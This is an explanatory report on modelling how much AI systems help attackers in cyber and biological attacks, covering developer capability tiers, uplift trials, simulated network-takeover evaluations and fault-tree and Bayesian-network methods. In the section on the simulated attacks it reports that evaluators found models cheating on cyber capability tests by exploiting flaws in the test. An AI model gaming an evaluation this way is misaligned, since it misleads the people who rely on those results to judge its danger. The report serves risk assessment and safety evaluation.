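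Any of the channels can involve partial or decisive help. In the SaferAI models, the language models acting as experts often described narrow bottlenecks. For attacks on large infrastructure, they judged that the AI of 2025 could not meaningfully help with the most sophisticated technical work, but that a system able to complete every test probably could. A small gain in capability could therefore turn partial uplift into decisive uplift and cause a sudden rise in harm. In the SaferAI models, each step of an attack either succeeds or fails, so they cannot represent help that gets an attacker halfway through a step.

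### The tiers developers use

AI developers also grade uplift in tiers, under names such as "capability thresholds" or "critical capability levels". When a model reaches a tier, the developer is supposed to add safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* has two tiers, describing High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented ones. Anthropic has two tiers for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has a single tier for cyberattacks.

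The last column of the table interprets each tier using the three uplift states.

| Tier | Attacker named | What the system must do | Nearest uplift state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with basic technical training | Enable them to create known threats | Decisive for novices |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Experts, or nobody | Enable a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a biological one without people | Decisive, even for experts |
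| OpenAI High, cyber | Nobody | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale | Partial or decisive |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without people, or carry out new kinds of attack from a goal alone | Decisive for most attackers |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Significantly help them obtain and use known weapons | Partial or decisive for novices |
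| Anthropic CB-2 | Nobody | Replace world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | Decisive for anyone without such specialists |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Nobody | Give enough uplift to add expected harm at a severe scale | Any |

OpenAI's two biological tiers both describe decisive uplift, so they don't separate it from partial uplift. The lower tier covers novices making known threats, and the higher tier covers experts making new ones. Read literally, neither tier would include a model that made experts much faster at producing known threats but didn't help novices.

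Anthropic's wording for CB-2 has moved from partial towards decisive uplift. In version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the tier concerned help for attackers such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in version 3.3, effective 26 May, to better match the threat it is concerned about. A model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems narrower, since a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best member.

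Anterola and colleagues report that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy described worrying cyber capabilities but left the exact threshold undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the cyber category.

### Capability, outcome and the words in between

Anterola and colleagues classify OpenAI's cyber tiers as capability-based, because they depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's cyber tier as outcome-based, because it depends on added harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without reaching Google DeepMind's tier. An outcome-based tier also depends on who can use the model, because restricting access to a few trusted testers lowers the expected harm without changing the model's capabilities.

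OpenAI describes outcomes in a separate column beside each capability. For High biological and chemical capability, the outcome is an increase in the likelihood and frequency of attacks by non-state groups using known threats. OpenAI uses this column to explain why the tier matters, but places a model in the tier based only on its capabilities. CB-1 combines the two approaches because it requires both significant help and weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

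A capability-based tier is easier to test before release than an outcome-based one, but it is further from what people care about. An analyst can use either if they put it at the right point in the risk tree. Reaching a capability tier is evidence about the uplift branch. Google DeepMind's outcome-based tier already combines that branch with the number of attempts and the resulting losses, so treating it as an uplift state and then multiplying by the probability of harm would count the same risk twice.

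Much of the wording leaves the boundary between partial and decisive uplift unclear. High biological and chemical capability requires "meaningful" assistance, CB-1 requires the model to "significantly" help, and Google DeepMind's tier requires "sufficient" uplift. If novices' chance of success rose from 1% to 2%, one assessor could call the uplift significant because the chance doubled, while another could disagree because 98% still fail. OpenAI's Critical cyber tier doesn't use those words, but it requires success against "many" "hardened" systems, so assessors can still disagree about how many systems are enough and how well defended they must be.

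Descriptions of attackers are also uneven. Zhang compared the published policies of twelve developers as of April 2026. Microsoft equates an expert with someone educated to PhD level. Magic, a smaller developer, gives an unusually specific description of one attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Other companies refer to "well-resourced" attackers without saying what resources they have. Stelling and colleagues found a similar lack of detail when they scored twelve companies' frameworks. None scored 25% or more for defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

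Some vagueness in the threshold may be justified, because nobody can measure a novice's chance of making a weapon to within a percentage point, and a precise threshold might give false confidence or encourage a company to stop just short of it. A company can keep room for judgment and still publish a few worked cases above and below the threshold. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell below the threshold or the company changed how it interprets the threshold.

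### Which models have reached which tier

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High in cyber capability, according to a company statement quoted by SecurityBrief Asia. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical tier. It repeated the designation in the system card, the safety document published with the model (OpenAI, 2026).

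The threshold in OpenAI's framework requires the model to find and exploit flaws "without human intervention", while OpenAI's announcement describes Astra slightly more loosely, as doing so "without a person guiding each step". A model that needed occasional human help would fit the announcement's description but arguably not meet the threshold. This matters for uplift because the person helping may need skills that a novice lacks.

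*CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed CB-1. Part of the evidence was that it could save even experts a lot of time. This is evidence of partial uplift for experts, but only indirect evidence about novices. The notes also report that Anthropic considered the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible". That estimate is compatible with the CB-1 judgment because it concerns the resulting harm rather than the help a model can give.

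"Probably crossed" and "cannot rule out" express uncertainty about a tier, so they shouldn't become extra tiers in a risk model. The analyst can split the probability between partial and decisive uplift, for example 60% and 40%, and carry both through the tree. Treating a tier that cannot be ruled out as certain would overstate expected harm, though it may be a sensible way to choose safeguards.

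Two models in the same tier can still differ in how much harm they add. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical cyber threshold (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). Terra costs a tenth as much per token (a chunk of text) as Astra, and OpenAI says Terra keeps the protections built for Astra. If attackers could get past those protections equally often on both models, they could afford more attempts with Terra. That would be volume uplift, which the tier doesn't measure.

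## Measuring partial uplift

A capability tier gives an AI system one label, but a risk model needs a probability for each uplift state: none, partial and decisive. Most of the evidence comes from uplift trials and automated tests. In an uplift trial, researchers give an AI system to some people but not to others and compare the results. In an automated test, the AI system attempts the task alone. Either test can record how far each attempt got and whether it finished, and these two measures often give different results.

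### From a test result to a probability

The analyst first specifies the attacker, the level of harm and the baseline. For each of the three uplift states, they then write down how likely the state seemed before the test and estimate how likely the test result would be if that state were true. They update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, multiplying the two numbers for each state and dividing each product by the sum of all three products.

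Suppose we want to know whether an AI system helps novices break into well-defended companies, and the system has completed a simulated attack in most of its runs. All the figures are invented.

| Uplift state | Probability before the test | Chance of this result in that state | Product | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 11% |
| Partial | 40% | 30% | 0.120 | 53% |
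| Decisive | 10% | 80% | 0.080 | 36% |

The third column is a judgment about the test, and the final probabilities depend heavily on it. If the simulated network has no defenders, a system that is useless against well-defended companies might still do well on the test. Raising the 5% to 20% for that reason changes the final probabilities to 33%, 40% and 27%.

The analyst also has to decide which result to use. An attack that needs 20 steps may cause its full loss only after the last one, and average progress is a poor guide to how often a system gets that far. Suppose System C stops at step 16 in all ten runs, while System D completes all 20 steps in six runs and stops at step 10 in the other four. Both average 16 steps, but D completes the attack in 60% of its runs and C in none.

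Unfinished attempts still matter if the attacker does some damage along the way, for example by stealing data at step 12, or if a skilled person can take over where the AI system got stuck. In a graded model, the analyst can account for partial damage by calculating, for each level of harm, the share of runs that reach the step at which that harm occurs.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of physical laboratory work shows how far the two measures can diverge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 could use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants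 worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, three of which formed a core sequence.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With two more completions, the AI group would have had the higher rate.

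The results for partial progress were different. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. On one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A statistical model of progress put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

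These results are compatible because AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get through the early stages, but they often still got stuck later. On one task, the AI group requested materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones, because the models frequently gave wrong answers. This is the pattern to expect from partial uplift, since a main obstacle remained.

However, the AI group's lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps aren't independent. Suppose 80 of 100 people with AI start a task and only 60 of 100 without it do, and the same share of each group drops out at every later step. The AI group will lead at every step, even though AI helped only with starting.

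*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should stop pursuing statistical power and asking whether uplift occurred, and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Its objection to a yes-or-no answer is sound, and detailed description can help explain where people get stuck. But a risk model needs an estimate of how often attempts succeed, which detailed descriptions of a few participants can't provide.

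### What the wide interval permits

So few people completed the core sequence that Hong and colleagues fitted another model after seeing the results, pooling data from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The late choice of analysis is a reason for some suspicion, though the alternative models they tried gave similar pooled estimates.

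The interval allows for AI cutting the chance of success by a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. An analyst can convert this into uplift states with the earlier cut-offs, under which a change of less than a tenth of the baseline counts as no uplift. If the logarithm of the ratio roughly follows a bell curve, the published interval implies these probabilities:

- about 77% that AI raised the chance of success by more than a tenth (partial uplift)
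- about 14% that it changed the chance by less than a tenth (no uplift)
- about 9% that it lowered the chance by more than a tenth (negative uplift)

Decisive uplift gets no probability here because the earlier cut-offs require a baseline below 1%, and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence. But the trial covered only part of what a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so they didn't test whether AI could help someone obtain a laboratory and materials or do those tasks in full.

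The 1.42 ratio also applies to a single task. For the sequence of three core tasks, the same model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which is lower than the 2.9 or so obtained by multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose AI raised the chance of completing the sequence from zero to 50% for one person in 50 and did nothing for anyone else. Among 77 people, that would add less than one completion on average. Hong and colleagues looked for groups that benefited more, such as people with more biology experience, and found none, but they could check only one task.

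The trial was also too small for the success rates that Hong and colleagues observed. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the observed rates, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against a doubling.

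### Other trials

Computer-based trials have found larger effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, that study had 57 novices and used models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial had models from the same generation, so newer AI probably doesn't explain the gap. The difference in tasks seems more important, since a correct answer is only one part of getting an experiment to work.

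Other laboratory trials in the comparison were very small. One with eight participants found no evidence of uplift, and another with ten found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

Evidence on 2026 models is even thinner. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial comparing how much the company's Beam model and a competitor, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Nobody carried out the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, though it acknowledges the small sample and one extreme result. That conclusion is too strong, because a small trial can easily miss a real effect and a comparison between two AI models can't by itself show that neither one helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

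### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Automated tests are cheaper to repeat with new models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, on which a full takeover takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The first completions appear in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026. Results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, followed in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

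| Model | Average steps | Full completions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 | Anterola and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | About 11 | 0 of 10 | Anterola and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | AISI, April |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI, April |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | AISI, May |
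| GPT-5.5 | 22 (Anterola and colleagues) | 3 of 10 | AISI, May |

Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The two Mythos Preview figures come from different versions of the model. AISI reported the average of 22 for the earlier version, which completed the attack three times, and the six completions for the newer version. The comparison is therefore probably not an example of an average hiding a large difference.

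The arithmetic also suggests a mix-up. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. Six completions would account for 192 of those, so the four failed runs would have averaged only seven steps each, compared with about 18 in April. AISI also counts three completions for GPT-5.5, not two, so by its figures GPT-5.5 completed the attack as often as the earlier Mythos Preview did.

Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 with the earlier Mythos Preview is more reliable, because both models' figures come from the same AISI evaluation. Average progress rose from 16 steps to 22, an increase of about 38%, while the completion rate rose from zero to three in ten. An analyst who tracked only the average would have seen steady improvement but missed the first completed attacks.

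Ten runs are still too few to estimate a completion rate precisely. The exact 95% interval for the true rate is 7% to 65% after three completions in ten runs, and 26% to 88% after six. The apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. With no completions in ten runs, the interval still extends to 31%. Anterola and colleagues list several models with no completions as having a success rate below 5%, but the run counts alone aren't enough to support that figure.

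Computing power also affects the results. AISI gave the newer models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that they were still improving at that limit. GPT-4o had only 10 million, and AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 just five times at the full budget. A criminal group willing to spend more might get further than the test suggests. Completions could also overstate a model's ability, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. An analyst should check that a model completed the intended attack and didn't exploit a flaw in the test.

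A score of zero can be hard to interpret. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, focuses on industrial equipment. The earlier Mythos Preview never completed it because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack the equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

In both networks, the model started with access, faced no active defenders, and incurred no penalty for setting off security alerts. In a risk tree, a completion rate of 60% therefore belongs only on the branch for finishing an attack once inside an undefended network. Suppose a group gets in on 20% of attempts and defenders fail to stop it half the time. The chance of a completed attack is then 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 6%, if the 60% still applies to real networks.

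These tests don't measure uplift directly, because they have no comparison group working without the model. The same completion rate could mean partial uplift for a skilled group that could already do the work in 20 hours and might mainly save time, or decisive uplift for a novice who had gained access but couldn't get any further alone.

### Larger targets and negative uplift

The difference between attempted and successful attacks also matters for target uplift. Murray and colleagues found no clear target uplift for extortion and mixed signs of it for infrastructure. AI seemed to draw groups towards large infrastructure targets, but successful attacks on large targets grew more slowly than successful attacks on small ones.

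A smaller increase in successful attacks can add more expected harm if each attack causes a larger loss. Suppose AI doubles successful attacks on small targets from 10 to 20 a year, each costing $1 million, and raises those on large targets from 1.0 to 1.3 a year, each costing $50 million. Expected annual losses rise by $10 million for small targets and $15 million for large ones. Comparing the effects of uplift across targets therefore requires multiplying each increase in attacks by the loss per attack.

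The apparent negative uplift for top-tier espionage and the extortion of large companies may partly reflect the narrow ranges that language models gave when acting as experts. Suppose the baseline estimate gives a 90% chance that an attack costs $1 million and a 10% chance that it costs $21 million, for an average of $3 million. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the usual cost slightly, to $1.1 million, but leaves out the small chance of a very large loss. The average falls to $1.1 million, so AI appears to cut the damage by almost two-thirds, although the expert thought it would make a typical attack worse.

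There is also a practical reason to doubt the espionage result. The simulated experts acknowledged that a top-tier group could probably limit any trouble AI tools caused it. Such a group could also stop using a tool that didn't help.

Negative uplift is more plausible for novices, who may not recognize bad advice. A risk model should allow for it, but an analyst who finds it should repeat the calculation with the full spread of the baseline estimate. If the negative result disappears, it came from using a narrower range.

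### Limits of uplift trials

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and identifies nine methodological problems. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings are more informative about independent research than about companies' internal trials. Several of the problems affect how much an analyst can learn from the laboratory trial.

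One difficulty is keeping AI away from the comparison group. Unlike an experimental drug, a chatbot is easy to get outside a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines also increasingly include AI. If members of the comparison group use AI and it helps them, the measured uplift will be too small. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools during sessions, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported using them for the study. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions.

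The AI system can also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI group two new models, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the final weeks. Paskov and colleagues note that a comparison can remain fair if everyone in the AI group gets a change at the same time, but the result then can't be attributed to any one model. Some changes are harder to spot. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests after an update, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version.

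Researchers can't recruit attackers, so they use students or professionals with different motives. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, and all were paid by the hour with a bonus for finishing the study. A determined attacker might work harder, or give up sooner without a salary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance.

Skill with AI matters too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected that people who had never used generative AI would gain little from it at first, but might succeed after six months of learning. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed on the one task where the researchers checked this, so extra use without better technique may not help.

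Participants also know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they try or how much they trust its advice. Researchers can hide group assignments from the people who assess the results, as Hong and colleagues did, but that doesn't remove the effect of participants' expectations.

A trial can usually cover only a few routes to harm. Finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others, so an analyst with evidence on one route should keep a wider range of probabilities for the rest.

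Published trials may also be unrepresentative. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the researchers didn't expect to publish three of them because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee complained that companies often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for the task. That makes it hard to judge whether a low completion rate reflects weak AI or too little time.

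The interviewees suggested several improvements, including access to fixed versions of models, shared sets of tasks and an amnesty for participants who admit breaking the rules. Fixed versions would make a trial's result easier to interpret, but the result would still go out of date. Repeating a trial with a new model means recruiting new participants, who may also be more used to AI than the last group.

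For the same reason, one interviewee wanted researchers to separate how well people can use a model now from how well they could use it after several years of practice. Hong and colleagues' trial addresses the first. An analyst assessing a model that will stay available for years also needs a separate, explicit estimate of how much attackers will learn.

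## Building the tree for several levels of harm

Tests and trials give the analyst a probability for each uplift state. The analyst then has to connect those states to the levels of harm. One ordinary fault tree can't do this because it has a single top event. The analyst can instead draw a separate fault tree for each level, add severity branches after a yes-or-no event, or use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables that can each take several values. The running example is simple enough to build in all three ways.

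### The numbers in the running example

The invented example uses the three levels of loss set earlier, divided at $10 million and $1 billion. The developer's AI system has no safeguards yet, and it gives each attempt no uplift, partial uplift or decisive uplift.

| Uplift state | Share of attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | No loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.8899 |
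| Partial | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.7798 |
| Decisive | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.0050 | 0.5950 |

Partial uplift doubles the probability of a loss at every level. Decisive uplift, which removes the obstacle that would otherwise keep the loss small, multiplies that probability by three at level 1, ten at level 2 and fifty at level 3. Even with decisive uplift, only one attempt in 200 causes a level 3 loss, because other things can still go wrong for the attacker.

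To find the probability of each level for an average attempt, the analyst multiplies each entry by its row's share of attempts and adds up the column:

- Level 1: (0.50 × 0.10) + (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.10 × 0.30) = 0.16
- Level 2: (0.50 × 0.010) + (0.40 × 0.020) + (0.10 × 0.100) = 0.023
- Level 3: (0.50 × 0.0001) + (0.40 × 0.0002) + (0.10 × 0.0050) = 0.00063

The remaining 0.81637 is the probability of no loss. Adding the probabilities from the highest level down gives the exceedance probabilities, which are 0.00063 for level 3, 0.02363 for level 2 or above, and 0.18363 for any loss.

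The example assumes one kind of attacker, so without the AI system every attempt would have the probabilities in the first row. The baseline exceedance probabilities are therefore 0.0001, 0.0101 and 0.1101. The system raises the chance of any loss by about two-thirds, but the chance of a level 3 loss more than sixfold. A real model with several kinds of attacker would need a table for each.

### A fault tree for each level

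In the first construction, the analyst draws three fault trees, whose top events are "a loss of any size", "a loss of at least $10 million" and "a loss of at least $1 billion". Each tree gives one exceedance probability. The probability of a single level is its exceedance probability minus that of the next level up, such as 0.02363 − 0.00063 = 0.023 for level 2.

Reliability engineers do the same for machines that can work well, badly or not at all. *Reliability Analysis of a Multi-State Truly-Threshold System Using a Multi-Valued Karnaugh Map* (Rushdi and Ghaleb, 2023) uses a separate yes-or-no function for each level *j* to show whether the system is at level *j* or above. A system is exactly at level *j* if it has reached *j* but not the level above.

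In the running example, the tree for a loss of at least $10 million has one route for each uplift state. On each route, an AND gate joins the uplift state to a loss of that size:

- No uplift: 0.50 × 0.0101 = 0.00505
- Partial uplift: 0.40 × 0.0202 = 0.00808
- Decisive uplift: 0.10 × 0.1050 = 0.01050

These add up to 0.02363. Addition works because an attempt can't be in two uplift states at once. The usual formula for an OR gate, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃), assumes that the routes are independent. In the tree for any loss, it would give 0.173 instead of 0.184. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate "CHOICE" gate for mutually exclusive alternatives.

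Software for yes-or-no fault trees can handle three uplift states if each state has its own yes-or-no variable. *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) credits this approach to Caldarola. The analyst must add the rule that exactly one variable is true. Otherwise the software would treat the variables as independent and give a 4% chance (0.40 × 0.10) that an attempt gets both partial and decisive uplift.

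Separate trees are most useful when large losses have different causes from small ones. But an analyst can't always build the higher trees by copying the lowest one and raising every threshold. Rushdi and Ghaleb's example is an aircraft with four engines, each of which scores 0, 1 or 2. The aircraft reaches level 2 when the scores total at least 4, such as when two engines have full scores or all four have half. A tree that included only engines with full scores would miss the second case. Similarly, ten victims losing $100 million each and 1,000 victims losing $1 million each both make a level 3 loss, so a level 3 tree that required a huge loss for each victim would miss some of the worst attacks.

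### A yes-or-no event followed by severity branches

The second construction keeps the top event, "the attempt causes a loss", and follows it with an event tree that sorts losses by severity. In the running example, the top event has a probability of 0.18363. Of the attempts that cause a loss, 87.1% end at level 1, 12.5% at level 2 and 0.343% at level 3. Multiplying 0.18363 by 0.343% gives a probability of 0.00063 that an attempt causes a level 3 loss, as before.

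This construction suits the available data. In their report on cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues observe that attackers publish very little, and that what they reveal is usually about successful attacks. Such records are poor evidence of how often attempts fail, but they are more useful for estimating the losses from successful attacks.

However, most past attackers had little help from AI. In the running example, only 0.09% of losses without uplift reach level 3. An analyst who raised the chance of any loss to 0.18363 but kept this old severity split would estimate the chance of a level 3 loss at 0.00017, about a quarter of the correct figure. Keeping the old split would cause no error if the system gave only partial uplift, which doubles the chance of each level in this example and so leaves the split unchanged. Decisive uplift changes the split to 74.1%, 24.7% and 1.2%.

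The analyst therefore needs a separate set of severity branches for each uplift state, as nuclear analysts start a separate event tree from each plant damage state.

### A Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to the variables they influence. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The running example needs only two nodes, with an arrow from uplift to loss. The table at the start of the section contains all the probabilities in that network.

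A fault tree is a special case of a Bayesian network. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, show how to convert any fault tree into a network. Each basic cause becomes a node with its own probability, and each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) explains that a network can also replace the gates' fixed rules with conditional probabilities.

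Portinale and Bobbio describe an industrial controller that fails if both its power supplies fail. They then add a spare supply, shared with other systems and available 30% of the time, so losing both main supplies now has a 70% chance of stopping the controller. An ordinary AND gate can't express that chance, and it also couldn't represent an AI system that usually, but not always, gets an attacker past an obstacle.

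Analysts can also use a network to infer causes from outcomes. In the running example, decisive uplift occurs in 10% of attempts but accounts for 0.0005 of the 0.00063 probability of a level 3 loss. If investigators learned only that an attempt had caused a loss of more than $1 billion, they should put the chance that the attacker had decisive uplift at 79%. For a level 1 loss, the figure would be 19%. In Portinale and Bobbio's controller, learning that the whole device has failed raises the probability that a given processor is faulty from 17.5% to 38.4%.

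The tables can become large, though. If the loss also depended on five attacker tiers and three grades of defence, the loss table would have 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 rows, each needing three probabilities. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

### What each construction costs

All three constructions need the same amount of evidence. In the running example, each takes 11 numbers. Nine are for the losses and two are for the uplift states, because the third state's share follows from the other two.

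| Construction | The nine numbers for losses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A fault tree for each level | Nine exceedance probabilities | Three trees to keep consistent |
| A yes-or-no event, then severity branches | Three chances of any loss and six severity shares | Easy to lose the uplift state between the trees |
| A Bayesian network | Nine level probabilities | Tables grow quickly as causes are added |

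The results agree if the analyst uses the same levels and the same dependencies between causes throughout. That agreement is only a check on the arithmetic and doesn't make the 11 numbers any more likely to be right.

Models that different groups build on different assumptions can serve as a check on one another. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts reached no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk, but increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several models. Two models might disagree about the size of a loss but still rank safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to choose among them. However, groups using different structures may struggle to compare their results at all. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks for setting thresholds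 but leaves open whether analysts should build one large network or a separate one for each class of threshold.

A sensible default is to combine trees with a Bayesian network. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues put small fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network because trees are easy to follow but handle shared causes and uncertain estimates less well than the network does. An analyst could add a separate tree for level 3 if the worst losses have their own causes.

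### Checking that the levels fit together

Every loss of at least $1 billion is also a loss of at least $10 million, so exceedance probabilities must not rise with the level of harm. If they do, the implied probability of a loss between two of the levels is negative. This mistake is easy to make when different people estimate the trees.

The chance of a loss at or above one level must be at least as high as the chance at or above the next level, both within each uplift state and overall. Suppose one team estimates that an attempt with decisive uplift has a 0.005 chance of a level 3 loss, while another estimates that it has a 0.004 chance of a loss at level 2 or above. The chance of a level 2 loss would then be −0.001, which is impossible. Checking only the overall figures would miss this error, because the overall chance would be 0.0135 for a loss at level 2 or above and 0.00063 for a level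 3 loss.

Uncertainty can cause the same problem. If a simulation draws each exceedance probability from its own range, it will sometimes draw a higher one for level 3 than for level 2. One solution is to estimate the chance of any loss, then the share of losses that reach level 2, then the share of those that reach level 3. For decisive uplift these are 0.405, 25.9% and 4.8%, which multiply to a chance of about 0.005 of reaching level 3. Since no share can exceed 100%, the exceedance probabilities can't rise with the level.

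The analyst should also compare the causes. Any combination of causes that is enough for a level 3 loss must also be enough for a loss at level 2 or above. If the level 3 tree includes an attack on a supplier that many companies share but the level 2 tree does not, the level 2 tree is incomplete even if its total is higher.

### Keeping shared causes shared

One cause can affect several parts of an attack. When an event appears in several places in a fault tree, Portinale and Bobbio convert it into a single node, so that it is either true everywhere or false everywhere. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

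The effect can be large. Suppose an attack has five obstacles, and an AI system is equally likely to help with all of them or none of them. The attacker gets past each obstacle 90% of the time with help and 10% of the time without it. The whole attack then succeeds 59% of the time with help and almost never without it, so the overall chance of success is about 30%. Averaging the probabilities for each obstacle first gives 50%, and multiplying five of those averages together gives only 3%.

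Ignoring a shared cause can also make the risk look too high. If the attacker needed to get past only one of two such obstacles, using the averages would give a 75% chance of success, when the true figure is 59%.

Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume independence, although the assumption is rarely justified. A language model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. But ten estimates form 45 pairs, and few analysts could estimate a correlation for each. Adding one node for a common cause, such as the attacker's skill, can replace many of those correlations.

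The trees for different levels of harm must also share their causes. In the running example, an analyst simulating attempts should draw one uplift state and one loss for each attempt and use them in all three trees. If the simulation drew them separately for each tree, the same attempt could cause a loss of at least $1 billion in one tree and less than $10 million in another.

Sometimes a shared cause changes how well something works without stopping it. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) gives the example of a star sensor that normally needs two of its four components to work, but needs three when a certain shared cause occurs. Similarly, a slow response by the authorities could make every successful cyberattack more damaging, whichever route the attacker took.

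SaferAI's models include only some of these links. Each simulation takes all its values from one expert, which preserves the links between that expert's estimates. The models don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although a higher chance would probably attract more attackers.

### Steps that partly succeed

Grading only the final loss leaves out partial success in the steps before it. In SaferAI's nine cyber models, each step either succeeds or fails, and an attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation that leaves out "degrees of success", such as stealing only some of the data. The assumption reduces the number of estimates needed, but one of the models still required 50 from each expert, each with a range and an explanation.

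This simplicity makes the result depend on how the analyst defines success. If an attacker steals all of a company's data on 10% of attempts and some of it on another 30%, the step's success rate is 10% if partial thefts count as failures and 40% if they count the same as complete thefts.

To relax the assumption that each step either succeeds or fails, the analyst has to add a "partial" state to each step and estimate how partial success affects the next step and the final loss. For example, an attacker who gets in but leaves identifying traces may be able to continue but face a greater risk of being caught later.

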